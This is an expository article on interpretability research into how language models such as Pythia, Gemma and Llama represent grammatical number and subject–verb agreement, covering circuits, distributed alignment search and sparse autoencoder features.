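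The fully trained Pythia-1b has gaps of +3.48 and −3.48, so the right verb is typically about 32 times as likely as the wrong one. Averaging out the whole circuit that Yao and colleagues found lowers the gap to +0.76, so the right verb is only about twice as likely as the wrong one. Necessity is (3.48 − 0.76)/3.48, or 78 per cent. Swapping in the circuit's activations from the source sentence moves the gap to −2.29, which makes the wrong verb about ten times as likely as the right one. Sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29)/(3.48 + 3.48), or 83 per cent.

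When the two gaps mirror each other like this, a sufficiency of 50 per cent leaves the model with no preference between the verb forms, and anything higher reverses its choice on average. The word "sufficient" is slightly misleading, because the rest of the model keeps running normally during the swap. A high score means the circuit can switch the verb in an intact model, not that it could produce agreement by itself.

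### Ranking neurons and testing them

Pythia-1b has 131,072 MLP neurons at every token position, far too many to swap one by one and in combination. Yao and colleagues therefore rank them first by relevance patching, which gives neuron $n$ the score

$$\text{score}(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[v_n\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v_n}\right]$$

where $v_n$ is the neuron's activation on the base sentence and $m$ is the agreement gap for that sentence. If the activation is 2 and the gap rises by 0.3 for each unit of activation, the score is 0.6. This is an estimate of how much the gap would shrink if the activation were zero.

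The estimate would be exact if the gap were a linear function of the activation, but a transformer contains many non-linear steps. Relevance patching replaces each of these steps with a fixed multiplication when it computes the derivative. For example, the non-linear function in Pythia's MLPs turns an input of 2 into 1.95, so the method treats it as multiplication by 0.98. It also keeps the attention weights and the rescaling factors at their values from the actual run. One forward and one backward pass are then enough to score every neuron at a position, and 400 sentences take about 40 seconds on a single GPU.

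The scores only suggest candidates, so the researchers test the highest-scoring neurons as a group, measuring necessity and sufficiency by averaging and swapping their activations. Heads are few enough to test directly. L13H7 was 67 per cent necessary and 68 per cent sufficient, while the next best head, L15H2, reached only 14 per cent on the lower of the two measures. Gemma 2B's main head has the same label as L13H7 by coincidence, since the two models come from separate training runs and a head's number within its layer has no meaning.

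The final circuit involved some judgement. Yao and colleagues started from high-scoring neurons, added a few by hand that another method had pointed to, and had 21. They then removed three whose loss made little difference. The remaining 18 neurons and one head fit the three jobs of an agreement circuit:

| Job | Components | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Registering number | 10 neurons at the subject, layers 1–12 | Become active on plural nouns |
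| Carrying it to the prediction | Head L13H7 | Writes the number into the stream at the last word |
| Favouring a verb form | 8 neurons at the last word, layers 14–15 | 3 promote the right verb, 5 oppose it |

The ten subject neurons detect plural nouns but barely distinguish singular nouns from words that are not nouns. Across 447 noun pairs, one in layer 5 had an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns and −0.10 on singular ones, compared with −0.11 on words that are not nouns. The readout neurons, however, signal singular subjects as well as plural ones. One in layer 14 is active after plural subjects and promotes "are", "were" and "have", while another is active after singular subjects and promotes "is", "was" and "has". The five opposing neurons favor the wrong verb form, and averaging them out increases the agreement gap by about a quarter. Yao and colleagues do not explain why the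 model has them. Gemma 2B also has a head that works against the right verb.

To test how much this small circuit leaves out, Yao and colleagues compared it with a larger set of components: all the MLPs in layers 1 to 12 at the subject, the same head, and all the MLPs in layers 14 and 15 at the last word. The larger set has about 6,000 times as many neurons but scores only five points higher on each measure, at 83 per cent necessary and 88 per cent sufficient. They then left the circuit unchanged and replaced the other MLP activations in this part of the model with those from random sentences whose subject had the opposite number. The gap stayed at +3.54. This is strong evidence that the other neurons along this route carry little information about number.

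L15H2 and neurons at the preposition also carry some of the signal. The path into L13H7 from the subject had only about twice the effect of the path from the preposition, so some of the number information reaches L13H7 indirectly, as in Gemma 2B and BERT. The circuit excludes the first MLP at the subject because averaging it out damages the model's predictions far more than averaging out a later one. Yao and colleagues suspect that this MLP builds the plural feature and that their ten neurons mostly pass it on and amplify it. Other researchers have looked for agreement circuits made of sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons.

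### Other sentences, and an adverb

To check whether their circuit handles agreement more generally, and not only in sentences with phrases like "near the doctors", Yao and colleagues tested it, unchanged, on three other sentence types and on 80 sentences from Wikipedia. They wrote the opposite-number versions of the Wikipedia sentences by hand.

| Sentence type | Example | Gap on the base sentence | Necessity | Sufficiency |
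|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 3.48 | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 4.48 | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 4.30 | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing in between | The guard | 6.49 | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia | The origins of Imagism | 4.29 | 73% | 82% |

Sufficiency was 82 per cent with 13 new subjects and 85 per cent with 36 new verbs. It stayed between 81 and 88 per cent when the sentences included adjectives or opened with a phrase such as "At the office".

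The circuit was weakest where the verb directly follows the subject. Activations swapped in from "The guard" also had less effect on the longer sentences (a sufficiency of 59 per cent on those with a prepositional phrase) than activations swapped in the other direction (85 per cent). This partly supports the idea that one mechanism handles adjacent verbs and another handles separated ones. But a necessity of 67 per cent means that the two cases share most of their components in Pythia-1b.

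The circuit failed when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Sufficiency dropped to 42 per cent, and after the swap the model still preferred the original verb, with a gap of +0.56. Pythia-1b normally handles these sentences well, with a gap of +3.70, so it must use components outside the circuit. Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight readout neurons work only when the last word belongs to a noun phrase. That would fit the results for most of the test sentences, which end in a noun, but not for the object relative clauses, where the circuit works even though they end in a verb. Nobody has yet searched for the neurons the model uses after an adverb.

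### How the circuit changes during training

Pythia's developers published copies of the models saved at many points in training, which runs for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each. Yao and colleagues used these copies to look for the circuit at different stages of training in Pythia-1b and in ten versions of the smaller Pythia-410m that differ only in the random seed used in training.

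The accuracy measure counts a pair as correct only if the model prefers the right verb in both sentences. At step 512 all the models still preferred singular verbs whatever the subject, and all scored below 2 per cent. By step 2,000 the median of the ten seeds was 96.9 per cent, and Pythia-1b scored 99.0 per cent. By the end of training these scores had fallen to 91.7 and 94.8 per cent. Pythia-1b's remaining errors all involve a distracting noun whose number differs from the subject's. Although its accuracy fell, its agreement gap grew slightly, from 3.21 to 3.48.

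The circuit shrank during training while accuracy stayed roughly level. For each stage, Yao and colleagues counted the top-ranked neurons at the subject needed to reach both 50 per cent necessity and 50 per cent sufficiency. In Pythia-1b the number fell from 555 at step 2,000 to 83 at step 5,000 and 21 at step 18,000, then rose to 41 and ended at 31. The later sets consisted mostly of neurons from the earlier ones, so training seems to have concentrated the task in some of the original neurons rather than moving it to new ones.

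The main head also changed during training. At step 2,000, the subject's number reached the last word mainly through L15H7, with L15H2 second. L13H7 overtook both by step 18,000, and at the end L15H7 scored under 4 per cent. The researchers used a form of path patching to test whether the neurons had switched heads as well. They held one head's input from the subject at its original value and measured how much of a subject neuron's effect disappeared. Neurons that had worked through L15H7 early in training worked mostly through L13H7 at the end.

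The ten seeds of Pythia-410m, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, show how much of this varies between training runs:

| Seed | Subject neurons needed, step 2,000 | Subject neurons needed, end | Main head, step 2,000 | Main head, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 12 | L22H11 | L22H11 |
| 1 | 462 | 6 | L19H15 | L19H15 |
| 2 | 345 | 48 | L23H10 | L21H9 |
| 3 | 491 | 30 | L23H11 | L23H0 |
| 4 | 446 | 255 | L17H8 | L22H6 |
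| 5 | 477 | 29 | L20H15 | L20H15 |
| 6 | 569 | 8 | L21H6 | L22H4 |
| 7 | 473 | 14 | L17H3 | L17H3 |
| 8 | 467 | 14 | L22H7 | L16H13 |
| 9 | 472 | 58 | L23H1 | L16H14 |

All ten circuits ended up smaller than they were at step 2,000. The main head changed in six of the ten runs, in no consistent direction. In seeds 3 and 4, training became unstable late on, and the number of neurons in their circuits jumped at exactly those points. Seed 3 could still do agreement afterwards, but its new set of 30 neurons included none of the 12 it had needed before. Seed 4 lost much of its accuracy and had to relearn the task, and training ended before its circuit had shrunk again.

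Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, had found something similar for whole heads and MLPs. They followed four tasks, including agreement, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Models of different sizes learned a task after about the same number of tokens, and larger models tended to have larger circuits. Individual heads gained and lost roles while performance held steady. They also report that the algorithm stayed the same as the heads changed, but they tested this only on another task, in which the model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For agreement, the best evidence that the algorithm stayed the same is that in Pythia-1b one head replaced another in the same role, between the same kinds of neurons. It is still unclear why circuits shrink. Yao and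 colleagues guess that the early, spread-out circuit serves as a scaffold on which training builds a more specialised one.

### One dimension inside the head

L13H7 handles 256 numbers at each position before its output matrix writes to the residual stream, and swapping the whole head swaps them all. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the part that matters. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed set of coordinates. Instead of replacing a whole activation, DAS replaces only its component along a direction $v$ of length one:

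$$h' = h_b + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b)\,v$$

Here $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and source sentences. The swap doesn't change the part of $h_b$ at right angles to $v$. As with a probe, training leaves the model's weights fixed and adjusts only $v$, so that the swap makes the model choose the verb that fits the source sentence as reliably as possible. If a variable needs more than one direction, DAS can learn several at right angles to one another. Researchers often score the result by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the model gives the output that the hypothesis predicts. They have also used DAS to study pronouns.

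Yao and colleagues trained a single direction inside L13H7 and scored it by necessity and sufficiency:

| What they averaged or swapped | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The whole head (256 dimensions) | 67% | 68% |
| The learned direction | 70.9% | 71.5% |
| The other 255 dimensions | −4.5% | −3.3% |

Swapping one direction has slightly more effect than swapping the entire head, because the other 255 dimensions together slightly counteract it. Three training runs from different starting points gave almost identical scores. Ferrando and Costa-jussà had found a single direction in Gemma 2B with a method that doesn't use the verb, which makes it less likely that the one-dimensional result is an artifact of DAS.

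Yao and colleagues also found a one-dimensional number feature in each layer of the residual stream, but its direction appeared to change from layer to layer as MLPs added more information about number. This fits Solinsky and Pakhomov's suggestion that "plural" has different vectors at different stages.

### Can a learned direction mislead?

DAS searches for any direction that changes the output as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) object in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that the direction it finds may change the output through a pathway the model does not normally use.

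They illustrate this with a tiny network that takes in a number $x$, stores it in three hidden units as $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second unit plus the third, which is $x$ again. Only the third unit normally affects the output, because the first is never used and the second is always zero. Suppose we swap activations from an input of 5, with hidden values (5, 0, 5), into an input of 1, with hidden values (1, 0, 1). Swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and the expected output of 5. But swapping along the direction halfway between the first two units, $v = (1/\sqrt{2}, 1/\sqrt{2}, 0)$, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 as well. The first unit differs between the two inputs, and swapping along $v$ adds half of that difference to the second unit, which then affects the output although it never does so in normal operation.

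Makelov and colleagues then found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like the one about John and Mary. The model has to keep track of which name came first, and earlier research had shown which heads write this information and which use it. Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction inside an MLP that lies between these two groups of heads and seems to play no part in the task, and another in the residual stream after that MLP. The table shows the percentage of the logit difference between the two names that each swap removes. A value above 100 means the preference reverses on average.

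| Location | Everything | Learned direction | Learned direction without the unused part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the MLP | −8 | 46.7 | 13.5 |
| Residual stream | 123.6 | 140.7 | 127.5 |

The unused part of a direction is the part that the next step ignores. An MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons and writes to a 768-dimensional residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output. Without the unused part, the MLP direction lost most of its effect, and swapping the MLP's whole activation had no such effect. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues even found a strong direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers, which suggests that the MLP direction reflects the geometry of the space more than anything the MLP has learned. They recommend using DAS in the residual stream,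 through which all information at a position has to pass, and checking the result by other means.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later components ignore, so a direction that accurately describes how a variable is stored will often have an unused part. They apply the test to the third unit of the tiny network, which is the real route. After they remove its unused part, the swap changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct answer.

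That calculation depends on leaving the shortened vector as it is, as Wu and colleagues do, even though the swapping formula requires a direction of length one. If the vector is stretched back to length one, the output becomes 5 again. The same happens with the misleading direction, because this network has only one output and both shortened vectors point the same way. So although the tiny network shows that a swap can work through an unused route, it is a poor place to try out the test for detecting one.

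Wu and colleagues criticise how the GPT-2 experiment measured success. The MLP direction changed which name the model preferred in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. They point out that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a consistent half-way shift matters, because a few such components together would change the answer. The two groups' results agree on where to look. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, the residual-stream direction had an IIA of about 70 per cent and the MLP direction about 4 per cent.

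The direction inside Pythia-1b's L13H7 is not in the residual stream, so the objection could apply to it, but the swap results suggest it does not. Swapping the whole head has nearly the same effect as swapping the direction alone, and swapping the other 255 dimensions has almost none. If the direction's effect came from an unused route, swapping the whole head should do little, as with GPT-2's MLP, and swapping the other dimensions should push the verb strongly the opposite way. The head's output matrix also maps 256 dimensions into 2,048, so it does not have to discard any of them, whereas an MLP's output matrix has to discard most of its input.

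## Sparse autoencoder features for number, gender and other grammar

Probes and distributed alignment search both start from a property the researcher has chosen, such as grammatical number, and look for its direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands of directions from unlabelled activations. These can include features that nobody thought to look for, but researchers must then work out what each feature responds to, what it stands for and whether the language model uses it.

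### Rewriting an activation as a few features

An SAE is a small network. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer vector $z$, a sparsity rule $\sigma$ sets nearly all the entries of $z$ to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from what remains:

$$z = \sigma(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is that feature's direction. For Pythia-70m, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) expanded 512 numbers into 32,768 feature strengths.

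Training adjusts the SAE on millions of activations and leaves the language model's weights alone. Under one common sparsity rule, $\sigma$ sets negative entries to zero and the loss penalises the sum of the others:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

Under the other, called TopK, $\sigma$ keeps only the $k$ largest entries, so the training loss needs only the squared error. Without any such rule, the SAE could assign one feature to each coordinate of $h$ and copy the activation perfectly, which would explain nothing. Under TopK, training does not update a feature that is never among the top $k$, so Solinsky and Pakhomov, who used this rule on Pythia-70m, periodically trained the unused features to reconstruct the activation using only those features.

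The reconstruction is never exact. Marks and colleagues' SAEs left between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance unexplained, depending on the component. Researchers who intervene on a feature usually add this error back so that they change only that feature.

Sparse autoencoder features don't come with labels. To label one, researchers collect the passages in which it is most active, and sometimes also the tokens whose probability changes most when they remove it. If the feature is most active on words like "lamps", "trucks" and "batteries", and removing it makes singular verbs more likely, "plural noun" is a reasonable label. For large dictionaries of features, a language model writes the labels. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) scored such labels with a test called fuzzing. A program marks the tokens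 where the feature is active in some passages and marks the wrong tokens in others, and a language model uses the label to judge which passages are marked correctly. A good score means that the label predicts when the feature is active, but the test doesn't measure how the feature affects the model's output.

### Splitting and absorption

The features a researcher gets depend partly on the SAE. A small dictionary might have one feature for plural nouns, while a larger one has separate features for plural people and plural objects. This is called feature splitting, and it isn't necessarily a problem, because the narrower features are still easy to recognise.

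Absorption is more likely to mislead researchers. Suppose a model represents "plural noun" with a direction $p$ and the word "children" with a direction $c$, both of length one and at right angles. At "children" the activation is $p + c$. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs both features to reconstruct this activation, with strengths that add up to 2. If the "children" feature instead has the merged direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, it can reconstruct the activation exactly on its own with a strength of about 1.41, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The "plural noun" feature then stays inactive at "children", although it responds to almost every other plural. Ablating it would leave the plural information at "children" untouched, so a researcher might conclude that the model handles this noun in some other way.

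*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that this happens whenever one feature occurs only together with another. In a toy setting with four features, an SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when the second occurred only alongside the first, it merged them as in the example. Chanin and colleagues also found a real case in Gemma-2-2B's spelling. One feature was active on most tokens that begin with "s" but not on "short", where a feature for "short" was active instead. The "short" feature overlapped only about a fifth as much with the "starts with S" direction as the first feature did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed about the same amount. When they removed that overlap from the "short" feature, ablating it no longer affected the model's spelling.

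"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds released by other people. In absorption, a general feature fails to fire on some tokens it should cover because a more specific feature fires instead. Changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate the problem. The tests cover only first letters, so how often grammatical features have such gaps remains unknown. Grammar offers many opportunities for absorption, since "children" always implies "plural" and "was" always implies "past".

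### Agreement circuits made of features

Marks and colleagues treated each SAE feature in Pythia-70m as a component that they could patch. Their sentence pairs, adapted from those of Finlayson and colleagues, put nothing, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause between subject and verb, or placed the subject and verb inside the relative clause. Like Yao and colleagues, they used gradients to avoid swapping every component individually. They estimated the effect of each swap as

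$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $m$ is the log ratio of the two verb forms' probabilities, and $a$ is the feature's activation in each run. To estimate effects more accurately, the researchers averaged the gradient over ten points between the two activations. The circuit consists of the features and error terms with the largest estimated effects.

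They then replaced everything outside the circuit with its average and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. They left the first two layers intact because features there tend to respond to particular words. This test is stricter than Yao and colleagues' sufficiency test, which leaves the rest of the model running normally. A circuit of fewer than 100 features and error terms preserved more than half of the preference, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to do the same.

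That comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of features. Each error term counts as one item but is a whole vector of unexplained activation, and removing the residual-stream error terms badly disrupted the model. The comparison also uses "neuron" to mean any single coordinate of a component's output. Yao and colleagues instead looked at neurons inside the MLPs, and their agreement circuit in Pythia-1b has only 18 neurons and one attention head. The two results don't conflict, since the models and measures differ, but they make it doubtful that only SAE features can describe agreement compactly.

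The circuit for agreement across a relative clause has two pathways. In one, features at the subject register its number and directly promote matching verbs. In the other, features that detect the boundary of a phrase or clause help move the number to the last word. Most of the same features handle agreement across prepositional phrases, but the circuit overlaps less with those for adjacent subjects and verbs, which fits the patching results. To keep the labelling manageable, Marks and colleagues described a version with 86 components, which preserves only 21 per cent of the model's preference for the correct verb.

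### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used features to repair a classifier. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70m's activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses', but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. A classifier can do equally well on such data by learning either profession or gender. Gender here means the gender of the person described, which English marks mainly through pronouns, names and words such as "actress".

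They found the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's decisions, read the texts on which each was active, and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. Many of these 55 promoted words associated with women in biographies of women. They set the irrelevant features to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column gives the percentage of the classifier's answers that match the person's gender, so 50 is ideal.

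| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The original classifier had mostly learned gender. Removing features and retraining on only the original, biased examples brought it close to a classifier trained on balanced data. The researchers could not interpret neurons well enough to choose which ones to remove by reading, so they used the balanced data to choose them, but removing neurons still worked less well than removing features. These results are good evidence that the labels describe what the features contribute. But Marks and colleagues knew that gender was the problem when they judged the features, and someone who didn't know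 this might have kept more of them.

### Features that languages share

Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that Gemma uses the same direction for grammatical number in English and Spanish. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for shared features in 23 languages. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, whose training text is over 90 per cent English, and of Aya-23-8B, built for those 23 languages. For each language and grammatical property, they trained a linear probe on the summed activations of a sentence, then used gradients to find the 32 SAE features that most influenced the probe.

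Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One was influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. When Brinkmann and colleagues ablated every feature that at least two languages shared, the probes' average performance in Llama fell to 61 per cent, which they describe as near chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64 per cent. Features for different properties overlapped much less, by 14 per cent on average. The overlap between masculine and singular was 41 per cent, perhaps because words like French "il" mark both.

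These numbers measure what the probes depend on, and Llama might not use the same features. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore set single features by hand while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish, and applied the probes to the finished translations. Changing one feature was often enough to turn present tense into past or masculine into feminine, and it rarely changed other properties, but for some properties it often failed. They also had to tune the feature's value for each language and property, usually to far above any value that occurs naturally, and the output sometimes repeated endlessly. Some features with a large effect on a probe had little effect on the translation.

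Solinsky and Pakhomov found similar sharing in the much smaller Pythia-70m. They also trained an SAE on the vocabulary's output vectors, and its main feature for plural verbs matched French "sont", Portuguese "são" and Italian "hanno" as well as English "are" and "have".

### Scores for tracking and control

In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave each feature one score for how well it tracks a linguistic phenomenon and another for how well it controls that phenomenon. They covered 145 phenomena in English and Chinese, from plural nouns and past tense to politeness, and wrote 50 sentence pairs for each. One sentence in each pair contains the phenomenon, and the other is minimally edited to remove it.

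For the tracking score, let $Z^+$ be 1 if the feature is active on the sentence with the phenomenon and $Z^-$ be 1 if it is active on the edited one. A feature counts as active if its activation is at or above its median. Then

$$\text{PS} = \Pr(Z^+ = 1 \mid Z^- = 0), \qquad \text{PN} = \Pr(Z^- = 0 \mid Z^+ = 1)$$

and the score, feature representation confidence, is the harmonic mean of the two, $2\,\text{PS}\,\text{PN}/(\text{PS}+\text{PN})$. PS and PN stand for the probabilities of sufficiency and necessity, but unlike Yao and colleagues' percentages they say only when a feature is active and nothing about the model's output. For the selected features in Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was 0.75 for English word forms and 0.82 for English syntax.

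The second score, feature intervention confidence, comes from setting a feature to 0 or to 10 while the model writes. GPT-4o judges whether the phenomenon became less or more prominent. Let $A$ be the success rate for suppressing it and $B$ the rate for strengthening it, with $A_r$ and $B_r$ the rates for random features from the same layer. The score is the harmonic mean of

$$E_{\text{abl}} = \frac{A - A_r}{A}, \qquad E_{\text{enh}} = \frac{B - B_r}{1 - B_r}$$

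For politeness, suppressing the feature succeeded in 44 per cent of cases, against 20 per cent for random features, and strengthening it succeeded in 60 per cent, against 32. These rates give values of 0.55 for suppression and 0.41 for strengthening, and a score of 46.9 out of 100. For the past tense, the rates were 48 per cent against 44 for suppression and 12 against 4 for strengthening, giving a score of 8.3. Jing and colleagues conclude that all the features they tested have clear causal effects. With 50 trials per feature, the past-tense result seems to me too small to count as a clear causal effect.

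 They suggest that several features share control of a phenomenon, so that the others compensate when one is missing.

In some of the sentence pairs, the two sentences also differ in whether they are grammatical. To remove the plural from "I like these books", Jing and colleagues changed it to "I like these book". A feature that separates these two sentences could be responding to number or to the error.

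### A feature for ungrammatical sentences

In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) tested whether models have features for grammatical errors. They used BLiMP, a standard collection of minimal pairs in which one sentence breaks one of 13 kinds of English grammar rule. In six models, from GPT-2 Small to the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, they picked the SAE features that were more active on the ungrammatical sentences and set them to zero. If these features detect errors, removing them should make the ungrammatical sentence more probable and leave the grammatical one about as probable as before. The effect should also pass a third test of whether it is specific to errors.

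Most kinds of rule passed the first test in most models, but only one kind, in GPT-2, passed all three with statistical significance. No single feature worked for all 13 kinds. In a typical failure, on subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, removing 15 features from layer 10 raised the log probability of the ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 but also raised that of the grammatical ones by 0.23. Those features probably respond to something more general, such as how unusual a sentence is.

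The third test is stricter than its purpose requires, because a model passes only if it assigns the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability on average after the removal. The failures on the second test are more informative. Hardy and Padó add that absorption may have hidden the right features, or that the information may be spread over several layers. Their result is therefore evidence against a simple, general error detector that current SAEs can isolate, but it doesn't rule out other ways of representing errors.

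### Plural as the marked number

Solinsky and Pakhomov studied grammatical number in the most detail, first in Pythia-70m and then in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. In Pythia they trained SAEs on the output of each attention and MLP block instead of on the residual stream, so each feature belongs to the block that produced it. They name features by layer (counted from zero), block and index, so 4:attn:429 is feature 429 of the attention output in layer 4. The prefix "we" marks features of the embeddings, and "wu" marks features of the vocabulary's output vectors.

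To avoid confusing number with aspect, they measured the model's preference over 367 verb pairs. They left out verbs that the tokenizer splits, such as "upholds", and forms that are often nouns, such as "houses". For each pair they took the logarithm of the singular form's probability divided by the plural form's. Without logarithms, "is/are", "has/have" and "does/do" would have swamped the other pairs. They weighted each pair by

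$$w = \frac{-1}{\ln\big(P(v_{\text{sg}}) + P(v_{\text{pl}})\big)}$$

because the model often prefers the wrong form of verbs it is very unlikely to use. A pair with a total probability of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.43, and one with 0.0001 gets 0.11. Further penalties reduce the score of a patch that changes which verb the model chooses, or whether it chooses a verb at all, and not just the verb's form.

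A cheap filter then reduced the number of candidate features. Cliff's delta compares a feature's activations on plural and singular sentences:

$$\delta = \Pr(b_{\text{pl}} > b_{\text{sg}}) - \Pr(b_{\text{pl}} < b_{\text{sg}})$$

It is 1 if every plural activation is higher than every singular one, −1 in the reverse case, and near 0 if the two groups overlap completely. Solinsky and Pakhomov kept features with a value above 0.7 or below −0.7. The value is 0.7 if, for example, the plural activation is higher in 85 per cent of comparisons and lower in 15 per cent.

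They patched the surviving features with values from the matching sentence and measured how much of the gap in verb preference each patch closed. The table shows the strongest embedding feature in each model. The first number in each cell is the result of setting the feature on a plural noun to its singular value, and the second is the result of setting it on a singular noun to its plural value.

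| Model | Feature | "The men in the park" | "The men that the dog sees" | "The man that the dogs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | we:97 | 63% / 26% | 64% / 21% | 74% / 19% |
| Gemma-2-2b | we:533 | 47% / 25% | 56% / 26% | 110% / 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | we:440 | 33% / 67% | 46% / 69% | 88% / 96% |

All three features are high on plural nouns and low on singular ones, as are nearly all the others that affected the verb. The exceptions were one embedding feature in Llama and some features in Pythia that appeared only in a set of longer sentences. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models mark the plural and treat the singular largely as the default. Linguists call such a contrast privative, and many describe number in human languages this way. In Pythia, and mostly in Gemma, it was also easier to make the model treat a plural noun as singular than the reverse, but Llama showed the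 opposite.

SAEs suit this question because their features are mostly either active or inactive. If a model stored number as a positive value for plural and a negative one for singular, an SAE would tend to need a separate feature for each. Without using an SAE, Yao and colleagues found ten subject neurons in Pythia-1b that detect plural nouns but not singular ones, which agrees with the SAE results on how these models mark nouns.

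Singular and plural both have a signal at the verb, as they do in Yao and colleagues' readout neurons. In Pythia-70m, feature wu:3016 promotes singular verbs by default, and a plural subject acts mainly by suppressing this feature. Other features promote plural verbs directly but have less effect. Solinsky and Pakhomov did not establish what activates wu:3016, which would require comparing prompts that call for a verb with prompts that don't.

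Eight embedding features passed the threshold in Pythia, and they divide plurals by meaning. One is most active on words for people, such as "women" and "investors", another on words for objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks", and a third on words from art and religion, such as "poets" and "saints". For sentences like "The men that the dog sees", the eight separate effects of making a plural noun singular add up to 360 per cent of the gap, so the features must overlap heavily or interact. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their SAEs split some features that belong together. In later layers they found pairs, such as 0:mlp:134 and 0:mlp:829, that behaved almost identically. Gemma and Llama each had fewer such features and a single dominant one.

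### How the number reaches the verb

In Pythia-70m, information about the subject's number reaches the last word by two routes. One runs directly from the subject. The other passes through the word right after the subject, such as "that", where one feature signals singular and another signals plural. Together, these two features control the feature 4:attn:429, which promotes plural verbs. This second route is consistent with the indirect route through the preposition in Pythia-1b.

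The indirect route also explains some of the model's mistakes. After a plural subject, 4:attn:429 is active on every word of the relative clause, even where the next verb should agree with a different noun. In "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should be singular to agree with "minister", but the feature makes a plural verb more likely. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the feature there, the model's preference for singular verbs rose. The route promotes plurals more strongly than singulars, which may also explain why the model does worse on this example than on "The lawyer that the ministers".

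SAEs did not reveal how the attention heads find the subject. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained one on the queries and keys of an important head and ablated its 1,024 features one at a time in the query. Ablation more than halved the flow of grammatical number information through the head for about 11.0 per cent of the features, compared with 11.6 per cent of random directions.

### Why setting a feature by hand is not enough

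Feature 4:mlp:961 looked like a good candidate for the plural signal. When Solinsky and Pakhomov set it to a high value at the last word of openings like "The man that the dog sees", plural verbs became more likely, and the effect was strong and consistent across many verbs. A researcher relying only on steering would have labelled the feature "the subject is plural".

They then recorded the feature's values without intervening. At the last word, the feature tracks the grammatical number of "dog" rather than "man", although the next verb must agree with "man". Pythia-70m therefore does not use the feature for this kind of agreement. Researchers can still change the verb by intervening on the feature, because later components respond to its direction regardless of what put it there. The model may normally use the feature for verbs inside the clause, where "dog" is the subject.

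A feature carries the subject's number only if its ordinary values differ between singular and plural subjects and swapping those values changes the verb. Brinkmann and colleagues first used probes to link their features to the right properties, but their translation experiments are closer to the first experiment on 4:mlp:961 because they set the features to values far outside the normal range.

Ranking features by gradient can also miss important ones, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in a feature, and a full-size change can behave differently. Solinsky and Pakhomov ranked possible patches by gradient and examined the top 60. For subjects followed by a prepositional phrase, the list included three plural features from the first MLP. For nouns inside a relative clause, it included only one of the three, although the other two also had strong effects at full size. In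 Gemma and Llama, the gradient ranking missed important embedding features, which they found only by testing every feature individually (16,384 in Gemma and 32,768 in Llama).

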